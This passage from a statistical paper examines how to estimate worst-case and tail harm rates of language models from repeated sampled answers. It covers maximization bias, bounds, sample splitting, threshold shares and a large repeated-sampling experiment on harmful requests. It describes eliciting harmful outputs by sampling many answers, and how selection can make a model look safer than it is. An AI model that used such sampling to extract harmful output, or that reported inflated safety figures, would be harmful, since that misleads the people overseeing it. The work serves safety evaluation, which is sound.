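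Positive correlation between the estimates can reduce the bias, because an error that raises or lowers them all together does not affect which one is highest. An evaluator looking for the worst of several attack methods can therefore try every method on the same harmful requests. Viakhirev and colleagues ran a comparable test with eight configurations of a small language model on MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the best measured score exceeded the best true score by 3.1 percentage points on average. When each configuration answered its own set of eight questions, the excess was 18.9 points.

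The two designs in that comparison used the same number of questions, but the shared design used 512 answers and the other used 64. Using eight times as many answers would alone cut the noise by a factor of about 2.8, so sharing the questions probably explains only part of the sixfold difference.

Bounds based on variance alone are loose for large $N$. According to Viakhirev and colleagues, they exceed what normal noise would give by a factor of order $\sqrt{N/\log N}$. A much better bound uses the fact that a harm estimate is a count of yes-or-no outcomes divided by $M$, and such counts are rarely many standard deviations from their mean.

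Let $Z_i=M(\hat p_i-p)$ be the number of harmful answers to prompt $i$ in excess of the expected number, with all prompts at the same rate $p$. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max_i Z_i}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\max_i Z_i}\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z_i}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest exponential is one of the terms in the sum. The calculation behind Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on sums of bounded variables, shows that each term on the right is at most $\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\lambda^2Mp(1-p)}{2(1-\lambda/3)}\big)$ for $\lambda<3$. Taking logarithms, choosing the best $\lambda$ and dividing by $M$ gives

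$$\mathbb{E}\max_i\hat p_i-p\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)\ln N}{M}}+\frac{\ln N}{3M}.$$

*Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) gives a general version for errors in either direction, with $\ln 2N$ in place of $\ln N$. The derivation assumes that answers to the same prompt are independent, but answers to different prompts may be dependent. It also covers prompts with unequal harm rates, provided $p$ is the largest rate and is at most one half.

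For the thousand prompts with a true rate of 0.01, the three bounds give these upper limits on the average of the largest estimate:

| Answers per prompt $M$ | Actual average | Limit from the count bound | Limit for independent noise | Limit from Aven's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.232 | 0.324 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| 10,000 | 0.0134 | 0.0139 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
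| 141,000 | 0.0109 | 0.0110 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

The count bound guarantees a bias of at most 10% only with roughly 140,000 answers per prompt, or about 140 million in total. The bias actually falls to 10% at around 107,000 answers per prompt, so a sharper bound would not change the conclusion much. Only 100,000 answers in total are enough to estimate the average harm rate of the same prompts with a standard error of 3%.

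### Why equal rates are the hard case

For a given worst-prompt rate, the bias is largest when every prompt has that rate. Lowering one prompt's rate tends to lower its estimate, so the average of the largest estimate also falls, but the true maximum doesn't change.

Suppose 999 prompts have $p_i=0.01$ and one has $p_i=0.2$, with 100 answers sampled for each. The largest estimate among the ordinary prompts is almost never above 0.08, and the outlier's estimate is almost never that low, so the bias in the largest estimate overall is less than one in a million. That estimate still has a standard error of 0.04, but this is sampling noise in a single prompt, and an ordinary confidence interval can describe it.

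If the outlier has $p_i=0.05$ instead, an ordinary prompt often has a higher estimate than the outlier does. The largest estimate then averages 0.062, which is 23% too high. This bias is far smaller than the 450% when all thousand prompts have $p_i=0.01$.

Smith and Winkler examined how the separation between options affects expected disappointment, using three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$ and noise with a standard deviation of one. The published figures contained an error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.85 at $\Delta=0$, 0.54 at $\Delta=1$, 0.21 at $\Delta=2$ and 0.07 at $\Delta=3$. The corrected figures are considerably larger than the originals for every $\Delta$ above zero.

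Disappointment is the gap between the winner's estimate and the winner's own true value. It is larger than the bias in the maximum because the winner is sometimes not the best option. At $\Delta=1$, the bias in the maximum is about 0.22 by direct calculation. The uncorrected paper reports the same figure, so the original simulation may have subtracted the wrong true value. Because of selection, a reported harm rate of 5% is more inflated as an estimate for the particular prompt selected than as an estimate for the worst prompt in the set.

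Safety-trained models may often be close to the hard case. If training has removed the obvious failures, many prompts with similar, low harm probabilities could remain, with no clear outlier.

### Very rare harm

A prompt with $p=0.0001$ and 100 sampled answers produces no harmful answers in 99% of runs, so its estimated rate is zero. In the other 1%, the estimate is at least 0.01, a hundred times the true rate.

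With 1,000 such prompts, the evaluator draws 100,000 answers in all and expects ten harmful ones. The chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000, so in nearly every run at least one prompt has an estimated rate of 0.01 or more, and the worst-prompt estimate is at least a hundred times too high.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* reports that estimated failure probabilities for Gemma-3N-E4B-it, a small Google model, were near zero with few samples and rose before settling. By contrast, the estimated maximum over many prompts usually starts too high and falls as samples are added.

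Blanchard and Voráček (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Local Glivenko-Cantelli*, work out how the largest error across many yes-or-no rates depends on the sample size, up to constant factors. For $N$ independent prompts with the same rate $p$, the error falls as $1/\sqrt M$ only once $M$ exceeds about

$$\frac{\ln(N+1)}{e\,p}.$$

For a thousand prompts, this is about 250 answers each at $p=0.01$ and about 25,000 at $p=0.0001$. Below that point the largest error is of order

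$$\frac{\ln(N+1)}{M\,\ln\!\big(\ln(N+1)/(Mp)\big)},$$

until $M$ is so small that the error is comparable to 1. At $p=0.0001$ and $M=100$ this expression gives 0.011, close to the actual error. When $Mp$ is far below 1, as it is here, the largest count among the thousand prompts is usually only one or two harmful answers, so the estimate is $1/M$ or $2/M$ almost regardless of the true rate. An evaluator who reports it is then mostly reporting the inner sample size.

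When harm is rare, the relative bias depends on the expected number of harmful answers per prompt, $Mp$. With a thousand prompts that have the same harm rate, the largest estimate averages about 105 times the true rate when $Mp=0.01$, 21 times when it is 0.1, 5.5 times when it is 1, and 2.2 times when it is 10. Guaranteeing a bias of at most 10% requires about 1,400 expected harmful answers per prompt, or 14 million answers per prompt when $p=0.0001$.

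Even a large study can overestimate the harm rate of the worst prompt. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 prompts. If every prompt had a harm probability of 0.0001, the largest estimated rate would average about 0.0005, five times too high.

### No unbiased estimator exists

With a fixed number of answers per prompt, no formula that uses the same answers gets the maximum right on average.

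Let $g$ be any estimator that takes in the $NM$ verdicts and returns a number. Each prompt $i$ has some number $h_i$ of harmful answers. The probability of any particular list of verdicts is a product of terms $p_i^{h_i}(1-p_i)^{M-h_i}$. The average value of $g$ is a sum over all possible lists of verdicts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,g=\sum_{\text{verdicts}}g(\text{verdicts})\prod_{i=1}^N p_i^{h_i}(1-p_i)^{M-h_i}.$$

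This is a polynomial in the harm rates, whatever $g$ is, so it cannot equal $\max_i p_i$ for all possible rates. To see why, let $p_2=0.5$, let every other rate except $p_1$ be zero, and vary $p_1$. The maximum is 0.5 while $p_1$ lies between 0 and 0.5, but it is 1 when $p_1=1$. A polynomial in one variable that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so no polynomial can match the maximum at all these values of $p_1$.

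Extra randomness in the estimator does not help, because averaging over it gives another polynomial. Knowing that all the rates are small does not help either, because the same argument works on any range that includes a tie. The argument does not rule out schemes that draw a random number of answers with no upper limit.

This argument does not apply to the success rate at $k$, because $1-(1-p)^k$ is a polynomial. The maximum over prompts has a corner wherever two prompts tie for the highest harm rate, so it is not a polynomial.

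Van Hasselt cites older proofs for other distributions, beginning with Blumenthal and Cohen's 1968 result for two normal means, as do Waltz and Okhrin in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022).

A similar-sounding quantity, the average maximum of $n$ observed scores, noise included, does have an unbiased estimator. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, consider a researcher who has trained $B$ versions of a model and wants to know the best score to expect from only $n$ of them. Applied to prompts, the method would predict the largest $\hat p_i$ in a smaller test with the same $M$, not the largest $p_i$.

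Their results are still a warning against choosing an estimator only because it is unbiased. In their simulations, the unbiased estimator had the highest variance, and a slightly biased one had the lowest mean squared error. The unbiased estimator also picked the wrong model more often in a comparison of two text classifiers.

### Choosing with one set of answers and measuring with another

Sample splitting replaces the upward bias with a downward one. The evaluator picks the prompt with the largest estimated rate in one set of answers, then estimates that prompt's rate from a fresh set. Because the fresh answers were not used to choose the prompt, their harm rate is an unbiased estimate of the chosen prompt's $p_i$. As an estimate of the maximum, however, it is too low on average whenever the evaluator might choose a prompt whose true rate is below the maximum.

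On average, then, the two estimates bracket the truth:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{split estimate}]\ \le\ \max_i p_i\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i\hat p_i\big].$$

The thousand-prompt example with equal rates is a hard case for the plug-in estimate, but the split estimate has no bias there, because every prompt that could be chosen has $p_i=0.01$.

In the earlier example, 999 prompts have a harm rate of 0.01 and one has a rate of 0.05. If half of each prompt's 100 answers are used to choose the worst prompt and the other half to estimate its harm rate, the choice is correct only about 16% of the time, so the split estimate averages 0.017. The plug-in estimate from all 100 answers averages 0.062. The split estimate's average is therefore almost three times as far from the true value of 0.05.

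More generally, Van Hasselt proves that in some cases every version of cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the results, has a larger bias than the plain maximum. But Viakhirev and colleagues show that the shortfall from splitting is at most the average of the largest noise term in the selection scores. The bounds above for the plug-in estimate therefore also limit the shortfall, with $M$ equal to the number of answers used for selection.

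In Van Hasselt's simulations of internet advertising, the best method depended strongly on the problem. With 1,000 ads that all had a click rate of 0.5 and 100 visitors each, the maximum observed rate overstated the best click rate by more than 15 percentage points. With click rates spread evenly between 0.02 and 0.05 and 300,000 visitors in total, using the maximum observed rate was the most accurate method for 30 ads and the least accurate for 3,000. With more ads, each ad had fewer visitors, and more ads had click rates close to the highest.

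He advises computing both kinds of estimate. If they are close, both are probably accurate. If they are far apart, averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because the error in either one may account for nearly all of the gap. The two estimates also bracket the true maximum only on average. In a single run, the split estimate can exceed the true maximum, especially when the measuring set is small. With 50 fresh answers to a prompt whose true harm rate is 0.01, the estimated rate is zero 60% of the time and at least 0.02 otherwise.

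That noise is easy to reduce because the evaluator needs fresh answers to only one prompt. If selection used 100,000 answers, drawing 10,000 more for the chosen prompt adds a tenth to the total and brings that prompt's standard error down to 0.001. Extra answers to that prompt don't correct a wrong choice, though. In the example with one prompt at 0.05, selection with all 100 answers finds that prompt about 38% of the time, so the fresh estimate averages 0.025 no matter how many fresh answers are drawn.

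Some estimators are designed to fall between these two. Waltz and Okhrin describe one that weights each option's estimate by the approximate probability that it is the largest. Its bias lies between that of the split estimate and that of the maximum, and can be positive or negative. The usual version assumes normal noise and estimates each option's variance from its own sample. This works poorly for rare harm because a prompt with no harmful answers among those sampled gets an estimated variance of zero, as if its harm rate were known to be exactly zero.

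A Bayesian estimate is not always better. Van Hasselt takes two options that both have a true rate of 0.5 and draws two samples from each. The larger observed rate averages 0.656. A Bayesian estimate that initially treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely averages 0.658, which is slightly worse. This prior implies that the larger of two rates is probably high, and the effect grows with the number of options.

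### The worst tested prompt and the worst possible prompt

The true maximum in all these calculations is the largest harm probability among the $N$ tested prompts. The largest harm probability among all prompts that users could write is at least as high, and usually higher. A finite test set therefore usually understates it, even if the evaluator knows every tested prompt's rate exactly.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a harm probability of 0.5 and the rest have 0.01. A random test set of 1,000 prompts contains none of the dangerous ones about 90% of the time. The worst tested prompt then has a true rate of 0.01, the plug-in estimate at $M=100$ averages 0.055, and the worst possible prompt has a rate of 0.5. Noise raises the estimate and missing prompts lower it, but there is no reason for the two errors to cancel.

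Drawing more samples from the same prompts doesn't help either, because it removes only the noise. As $M$ grows, the plug-in estimate in this example falls from 0.055 towards 0.01, further from 0.5. Estimating the harm rate of prompts outside the test set requires an assumption about the upper tail of the distribution of harm probabilities. An upper confidence limit for the worst tested prompt is possible, even though an unbiased estimate is not, but it does not cover untested prompts.

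With a fixed budget, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Spreading the same 100,000 answers over 10,000 prompts, with ten answers each, raises the chance of including a dangerous prompt from 10% to 63%, but it also raises the average of the largest estimate among the ordinary prompts from 0.055 to 0.27. A prompt with a true rate of 0.5 would usually still stand out, since about five of its ten answers would be harmful. A prompt with a true rate of 0.1 would typically yield one harmful answer, which would make it indistinguishable from the roughly 910 ordinary prompts that also yield one.

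## The share of prompts above a threshold, and the harm rate among flagged prompts

An evaluator who cannot reliably estimate the worst-case harm rate might instead estimate the exceedance share, the share of prompts with a harm probability above a threshold $\tau$. This share depends on many prompts instead of one, and its bias falls faster than that of a maximum. Most of the theory comes from finance.

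### A bank's version of the problem

A bank that holds complex contracts wants to know the probability that its losses will exceed some limit by a future date. In the outer step, it draws a market scenario, a set of interest rates, share prices and so on for that date. The portfolio's value in that scenario is an expected value over everything that could happen afterwards, and because the contracts are complex, the bank has to estimate it with an inner simulation. It then counts the scenarios in which the estimated loss exceeds the limit. The exceedance share is the same calculation with prompts in place of scenarios and harm probabilities in place of losses.

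Insurers face the reverse problem, where the share is fixed and the threshold is unknown. Boumezoued and colleagues note that the European Union's Solvency II rules use the loss that a company has a 0.5% probability of exceeding over one year.

Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, a Federal Reserve working paper that became a journal article in 2010, prove that the bias is of order $1/M$. Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2011), in *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, trace the first analysis to a 1998 thesis by Lee, which reached the same formulas from different assumptions. If $Y$ is the true loss, $f$ its density, $u$ the limit and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single inner draw, then

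$$P(\hat Y>u)-P(Y>u)=-\frac1M\,\frac{d}{du}\Big[\tfrac12 f(u)\,\mathbb{E}(\sigma^2\mid Y=u)\Big]+O(M^{-3/2}).$$

The theorem assumes that the true loss and the inner error (multiplied by $\sqrt M$ so that it does not shrink) have a joint density with two derivatives in the loss. The density and these derivatives must also stay below bounds that depend only on the error and have finite fourth moments, uniformly in $M$. Roughly, the scenarios' true losses must not cluster at the limit, and the noise must not have very heavy tails.

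Under these conditions, estimates that use a threshold converge at the same rates as those that use a smooth formula, and the same rule for splitting a budget applies. This is why the cancer-clinic simulation by Rainforth and colleagues showed those rates even though their theorem did not cover it.

Giles and Haji-Ali (2018), in *Multilevel Nested Simulation for Efficient Risk Estimation*, bound the share of scenarios that land on the wrong side of the limit by a quantity that falls only as $1/\sqrt M$. The noise is about $1/\sqrt M$ in size, so any scenario within roughly that distance of the limit can cross it. But scenarios cross in both directions and the crossings nearly cancel, so the jump causes a net error of only order $1/M$. The estimated share can therefore be fairly accurate even when the list of flagged prompts is inaccurate.

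In *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation*, Xu and Wang (2026) integrate over one of the outer variables, which turns the step into a smooth function and makes the calculation more efficient. They point out that the bias stays the same, because it comes from the inner noise.

### The bias formula for harm rates

A single answer to a prompt with harm probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If $f$ is now the density of $p(x)$ across prompts, the formula becomes

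$$\text{bias}\approx-\frac{1}{2M}\,\frac{d}{d\tau}\big[\tau(1-\tau)f(\tau)\big].$$

The Taylor formula for smooth functions leads to the same result. For a smooth $g$, the bias averaged over prompts is

$$\frac{1}{2M}\int g''(p)\,p(1-p)f(p)\,dp=-\frac{1}{2M}\int g'(p)\,\big[p(1-p)f(p)\big]'\,dp,$$

where the second form comes from integration by parts and assumes that $g$ is flat near 0 and 1. Now let $g$ be a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 in a narrow interval around $\tau$. Its slope is zero outside that interval and has a total area of 1 inside it, so the integral picks out the value of $[p(1-p)f(p)]'$ at $\tau$. *Weak error for nested Multilevel Monte Carlo* (2018) uses smooth test functions in a similar way to derive further terms of the expansion. The Taylor formula alone does not justify making the ramp narrower than the noise, which is why the theorem needs a smooth density.

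The sign of the bias depends on the slope of the density. If $f$ falls steeply at $\tau$, more prompts lie just below the threshold than just above it, so noise moves more prompts up across the threshold than down, and the estimated share is too high. Gordy and Juneja expect an upward bias at the loss levels that matter in practice. Noise spreads the distribution out without changing its mean, and unless the noisy and true distributions cross infinitely often, the noisy one has at least as large a tail beyond some level.

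Suppose the share of prompts above $\tau$ is $C\tau^{-a}$, a power law in which doubling the threshold divides the share by $2^a$. Then $f(\tau)=aC\tau^{-a-1}$. For small $\tau$ the factor $1-\tau$ is close to 1, so the bracket is about $aC\tau^{-a}$ and its derivative is $-a^2C\tau^{-a-1}$. Dividing the bias by the true share gives

$$\text{relative bias}\approx\frac{a^2}{2M\tau}.$$

$M$ therefore has to grow in proportion to $1/\tau$. A relative bias of 10% requires $M = 5a^2/\tau$. For $\tau=0.01$, that is 500 answers per prompt when $a=1$ and 2,000 when $a=2$. For $\tau=0.0001$, it is 50,000 and 200,000.

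Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviours by assuming a different upper tail, in which the share of prompts above $\tau$ is proportional to $(\ln 1/\tau)^k$. For small $\tau$, the same calculation gives a relative bias of about $k(k-1)/(2M\tau\ln^2\tau)$. The logarithm varies slowly, so this tail mainly changes the constant, and the required $M$ still grows almost in proportion to $1/\tau$.

### An exact example

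The formula is asymptotic, so we compare it with a case we can solve exactly. Let $p(x)$ follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, whose density is $99(1-p)^{98}$. The average harm probability is 1%, most prompts are below that, and the share of prompts above $\tau$ is $(1-\tau)^{99}$. For $\tau=0.05$ the true share is 0.0062, or about one prompt in 160.

The number of harmful answers $h$ in $M$ tries then has a simple distribution:

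$$P(h\ge k)=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{M-i}{M+99-i}.$$

If the evaluator counts the prompts with $\hat p(x)$ strictly above 0.05, the estimated share has these averages:

| Answers per prompt $M$ | Harmful answers needed to count | Average estimated share | Prediction of the bias formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.0917 | 0.136 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.0271 | 0.071 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.0363 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.0149 | 0.0192 |
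| 1,000 | 51 | 0.0072 | 0.0075 |
| 10,000 | 501 | 0.0063 | 0.0064 |

With 100 answers per prompt, the estimate is 2.4 times the true share, and with 1,000 it is still about 16% too high. Adding prompts does not reduce this bias. With 10,000 prompts and 100 answers to each, the standard error would be about 0.0012 and the bias would be 0.0087, about seven times as large.

The bias reverses direction at low thresholds, and for this distribution the bias formula changes sign at $\tau=0.01$. At $\tau=0.005$ the true share is 0.61, but with 100 answers per prompt the estimate averages 0.50, because half of all prompts yield no harmful answer.

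The formula is inaccurate in the first rows of the table, where $M\tau$ is 0.5 or 1. If $M\tau$ is below 1, a single harmful answer puts $\hat p(x)$ above the threshold. The estimated exceedance share then equals the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in $M$ attempts, which is the success rate at $k=M$ and does not depend on $\tau$. With ten answers per prompt, an evaluator would report 9% for thresholds of both 0.05 and 0.001, although the true shares are 0.6% and 91%.

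### Rounding

The estimated share in the table rises between $M=20$ and $M=50$ because of the same rounding effect as in the cancer-clinic simulation. The cutoff is a whole number of harmful answers, so it jumps as $M$ grows. This effect is separate from the bias that the formula describes.

The effect is easiest to see at $M=119$ and $M=120$. With 119 answers, six harmful ones give a rate of 0.0504, which is above the 0.05 threshold. With 120, six give exactly 0.05, so a prompt needs seven to be counted. That one extra answer per prompt lowers the average estimated share from 0.0250 to 0.0137. Changing "above" to "at or above" causes a similar jump. At $M=100$, it would also count prompts with exactly five harmful answers, raising the estimate from 0.0149 to 0.0305.

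Rounding shifts the effective threshold by at most $1/(2M)$, so it changes the share by up to about $f(\tau)/(2M)$ in either direction. This change remains of the same order as the bias as $M$ grows. For a power-law tail, it can be as large as $1/a$ times the bias. In the Beta example it is a quarter of the bias, and at $M=1{,}000$ subtracting it from the formula's prediction of 0.0075 gives the exact value of 0.0072.

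Strictly, the theorem does not apply to counts, because a count has no density. Gordy and Juneja suggest adding a tiny amount of normal noise to both the true loss and the inner error when their smoothness condition fails. A similar fix for harm rates is to add a random number, drawn uniformly between $-1/(2M)$ and $1/(2M)$, to each $\hat p(x)$, which fills the gaps between possible values. This removes the jump but not the ordinary bias, and the average estimated share becomes 0.0197 at $M=119$ and 0.0196 at $M=120$.

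Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, faced the same difficulty with loan defaults. The state of the economy sets the default probability for all the loans, much as a prompt sets the harm probability for all its answers. He wanted a high percentile of the default rate among $n$ loans. The derivatives in his correction formula may not exist, because the number of defaults is discrete, but he used the formula anyway, citing earlier work that found it could still give sensible results. It also does so in the Beta example, as long as $M\tau$ is well above 1.

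### Why a small inner sample can suffice for a bank

Gordy and Juneja's main practical conclusion is that a relatively small inner sample can be enough. In their example, with a portfolio of 100 positions and a budget of about 1,000 inner draws, the best $M$ is under 6. With 64 times the budget, the best $M$ is only about four times as large. Their approximation of the bias is off by about 6% at $M=8$, and by less than 17% even at $M=2$.

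That advice does not carry over to rare harm. In their example, the variance of one inner draw is about the same as the variance of true losses across scenarios. In the Beta example, one answer to a prompt at the threshold has a variance of 0.0475, while harm probabilities have a variance of 0.0001 across prompts. It takes roughly 500 answers per prompt to make the noise as small, relative to the variance across prompts, as it is with a single inner draw in the bank's case. A bank can also average over many positions, whereas a prompt has only its own answers. If the bank prices its positions with independent simulations, their errors partly cancel, and Gordy and Juneja show that a single inner draw per scenario is best for a large enough portfolio with a limited budget.

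The same rule for splitting a budget applies, with $b\approx1.3$ and $v\approx0.0062$. A million answers should go to about 1,220 prompts, with 820 answers each. The typical error is then about 0.003, nearly half of the true share. On average, fewer than eight of those prompts are truly above the threshold, so the estimate would be rough even without noise in the answers.

The list of prompts above the threshold is even less reliable. At $M=1{,}000$, about a third of the prompts on the list have a true rate below 0.05, and the list omits more than a fifth of the prompts with a true rate above 0.05. These errors mostly cancel in the share, but they matter to anyone who wants to fix the listed prompts.

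A fixed list of prompts is easier to handle, as it was for smooth formulas. *Computing the Distribution Function of a Conditional Expectation via Monte Carlo* (Lee and Glynn, 2003) covers outer variables with a finite or countable set of values. Broadie and colleagues report that the resulting mean squared error is of order $(\log T)/T$, instead of $T^{-2/3}$. Once the noise is small compared with the gap between the threshold $\tau$ and the closest prompt on a finite list, the chance of putting any prompt on the wrong side falls exponentially in $M$. Until then, a long list with many prompts near $\tau$ behaves much like a continuous population.

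### Thresholds in studies of language models

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and took the probability of a particular keyword directly from the model, so there was no inner noise from estimating $\hat p(x)$. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 answers per prompt, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced anything harmful.

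A hundred answers per prompt are plenty for estimating the share of prompts above a threshold of 0.5. If the tail is a power law with $a=1$, the relative bias is about 1%. But the forecasts extrapolate from the ten highest estimated rates in the evaluation set, which can be far below 0.5. If exactly ten prompts had produced harmful answers, the tenth could have an estimated rate of 0.01, based on a single harmful answer. Sampling noise at such low rates raises the upper percentiles of the estimates. In the Beta example, the 99th percentile of the true rates is 4.5%, but the 99th percentile of the rates estimated from 100 answers per prompt is 6%.

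Gordy and Juneja also give the bias of such a percentile as the bias of the share divided by the density at the threshold, $f(\tau)$. For a power law, the relative bias of the percentile is therefore $a/(2M\tau)$, which is the relative bias of the share divided by $a$. When the tail is steep, a small error in the threshold corresponds to a large error in the share.

Angell and colleagues use the exceedance share to predict the worst of many future prompts. If a share $s$ of the population lies above $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts does is

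$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

This can magnify the absolute bias. In the Beta example with $n=100$, the true chance is 46%, but the average estimated share at $M=100$ would give 78%.

They tested the method on 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests. They estimated $s$ from 30% of these, and the resulting predictions agreed well with the remaining 70%. The harm probabilities in the larger group were presumably also estimates, with similar noise. This comparison would not reveal a bias common to both groups, so it tests the error from sampling prompts more than the error from sampling answers.

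### Conditions fixed in advance

A condition that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, its language or a classifier's label for it, adds no bias to the conditional harm rate (the average $p(x)$ among prompts that meet the condition). It only reduces $N$. If 2% of 10,000 prompts are about chemistry, the harm rate for chemistry is estimated from 200 prompts, and its error bar should be calculated from that number.

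The evaluator must also choose the topic in advance. Reporting the highest estimated rate among fifty topics reintroduces the bias that comes from reporting the highest estimated rate among prompts.

Some conditions apply to answers instead of prompts, as when a filter reads each answer and the evaluator wants to know what share of the blocked answers are harmful. That share is the rate of answers that are both blocked and harmful, divided by the rate of blocked answers. Both rates are ordinary averages, so one answer per prompt is enough. Dividing them introduces a small bias, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The nested problem appears only when the condition concerns a prompt's underlying rate.

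### Conditions decided by the same answers

An evaluator might flag every prompt with more than 5% harmful answers and report the average rate among them. In the Beta example, a prompt with 6 harmful answers in 100 has an estimated rate of 6%, but fresh answers to such prompts would be harmful only 3.5% of the time on average.

The reason is regression to the mean. A prompt with a true rate of 3% can reach 6% through bad luck, and one with a true rate of 9% can fall to 6% through good luck. But harm probabilities near 3% are over 500 times as common as those near 9%, so bad luck is the far more likely explanation. For this distribution, the expected rate in fresh answers after $h$ harmful ones in $M$ is

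$$\frac{h+1}{M+100}=\frac{M}{M+100}\,\hat p+\frac{100}{M+100}\times0.01.$$

A prompt's expected rate is a weighted average of its observed rate and the population's 1%. The weights are equal at $M=100$, and the observed rate's weight rises to 0.91 at $M=1{,}000$.

Prompts with $\hat p(x)$ above 0.05 at $M=100$ have an average estimated rate of 6.9% and an average true rate of 4.0%. A weaker condition can distort the estimate more. If the evaluator draws 20 answers per prompt and flags every prompt with at least one harmful answer, the flagged prompts have an average estimated rate of 6.0% and an average true rate of 1.8%.

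As with the worst prompt, the remedy is sample splitting. Fresh answers to the flagged prompts give an unbiased estimate of the harm rate for those prompts. Testing 10,000 prompts with 100 answers each would flag about 150 of them, and drawing 100 fresh answers for each flagged prompt adds only 1.5% to the million answers already drawn. The evaluator should not combine the two sets, because pooling them equally would give 5.5%, which still contains half of the error.

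Splitting the original 100 answers is a poorer substitute because the flagged group contains more false alarms. With 50 answers used for flagging, three must be harmful for a prompt to be flagged, and the flagged prompts have an average true rate of 3.0% instead of 4.0%. The other 50 answers measure this group's rate correctly.

Fresh answers also do not estimate the harm rate among prompts that are truly above the threshold. In the Beta example, that rate is 5.95%, while fresh answers give 4.0% for the flagged prompts. A company that will apply a stronger safeguard to whatever its test flags needs the rate for the flagged prompts. An evaluator who wants to report how bad the worst part of the population is needs the rate for prompts truly above the threshold, which fresh answers alone will understate.

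The same effect can make a new model look safer than the old one. Suppose an evaluator collects the prompts on which the old model gave more than 5 harmful answers in 100, and then tests a new model on them. Even if the new model is identical to the old one, the measured rate on these prompts will fall from 6.9% to 4.0%, an apparent improvement of more than 40%. A fair comparison needs fresh answers from both models.

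### The average over the worst few percent

The exceedance share counts a prompt with a harm probability of 6% the same as one with 90%. An alternative is to average $p(x)$ over the worst 1% of prompts, or some other share $\alpha$. In finance this average is called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk, and Gordy and Juneja give a similar reason for using it, that a percentile does not reflect how large the losses beyond it are.

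The plug-in estimate averages the highest $\alpha N$ estimated rates. For a given set of prompts, the plug-in estimate is never too low on average and an estimate from fresh answers is never too high on average, for the same reasons as with the single worst prompt.

When $f$ is smooth and $\tau_\alpha$ is the harm probability that a share $\alpha$ of prompts exceed, the bias is about

$$\frac{\tau_\alpha(1-\tau_\alpha)f(\tau_\alpha)}{2\alpha M}.$$

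The final equation in Gordy and Juneja's working paper lacks the factor $1/\alpha$, although an earlier step of their derivation includes it. In the Beta example with $\alpha=0.01$ and $M=1{,}000$, the formula with the factor gives a bias of 0.22 percentage points, which matches the exact calculation. Without the factor, the formula would give a bias a hundred times smaller.

The table compares the two tail averages in the Beta example:

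| Average harm rate | True value | $M=100$, same answers | $M=100$, fresh answers | $M=1{,}000$, same answers | $M=1{,}000$, fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 5% | 5.95% | 6.94% | 3.97% | 6.05% | 5.59% |
| Worst 1% of prompts | 5.50% | 7.40% | 4.20% | 5.72% | 5.29% |

In the first row, the error from using the same answers to select the group and measure its harm rate can be in either direction, because noise affects both which prompts are in the group and their measured rates. In the second row, the size of the group is fixed, so the direction of the error is known.

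Fixing the size of the group also removes most of the rounding problem. Going from 119 to 120 answers per prompt, which nearly halved the exceedance share, changes the average over the worst 1% only from 7.13% to 7.12%. A prompt that crosses the boundary has almost the same estimated rate as the prompt that replaces it, so the swap changes the slope of the average but doesn't make the average jump. Giles and Haji-Ali find that, for this reason, estimating conditional value at risk to high precision takes less computation than estimating a threshold probability when both use multilevel methods, which combine inner samples of several sizes.

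If the prompts are a random sample, a small $N$ also biases the estimate, but downward. The worst 1% of 1,000 prompts is only ten prompts, and even if every $p(x)$ were known exactly, their mean would on average be slightly below the population's figure. This error shrinks as $1/N$, so it is usually small compared with the bias from the answers, but the ten rates also vary a lot from one sample of prompts to the next.

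## The case for direct sampling, with effort placed where it matters

Every bias described so far shrinks as $M$, the number of answers per prompt, grows. The simplest way to reduce these biases is to draw many more answers from the deployed model, mostly for the prompts that affect the result. An evaluator can do this through the same interface as any user, without access to the model's weights, so the answers reflect whatever filters and hidden instructions the developer has added. The method assumes nothing about how harm probabilities are distributed across prompts.

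Error bars are also simple to compute. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated rate of 0.001, with an exact 95% interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues use the same example, although they misprint the upper end as 0.00018.

### Ten thousand answers per request

The largest experiment of this kind is theirs, with the 313 harmful requests described earlier. For all five models, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer was:

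| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looks about as safe as Llama-3.1-8B in the first column and far safer in the second. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 answers per request, and to more requests after that. Both rankings are correct, because the success rates at 10 and 10,000 attempts are different quantities.

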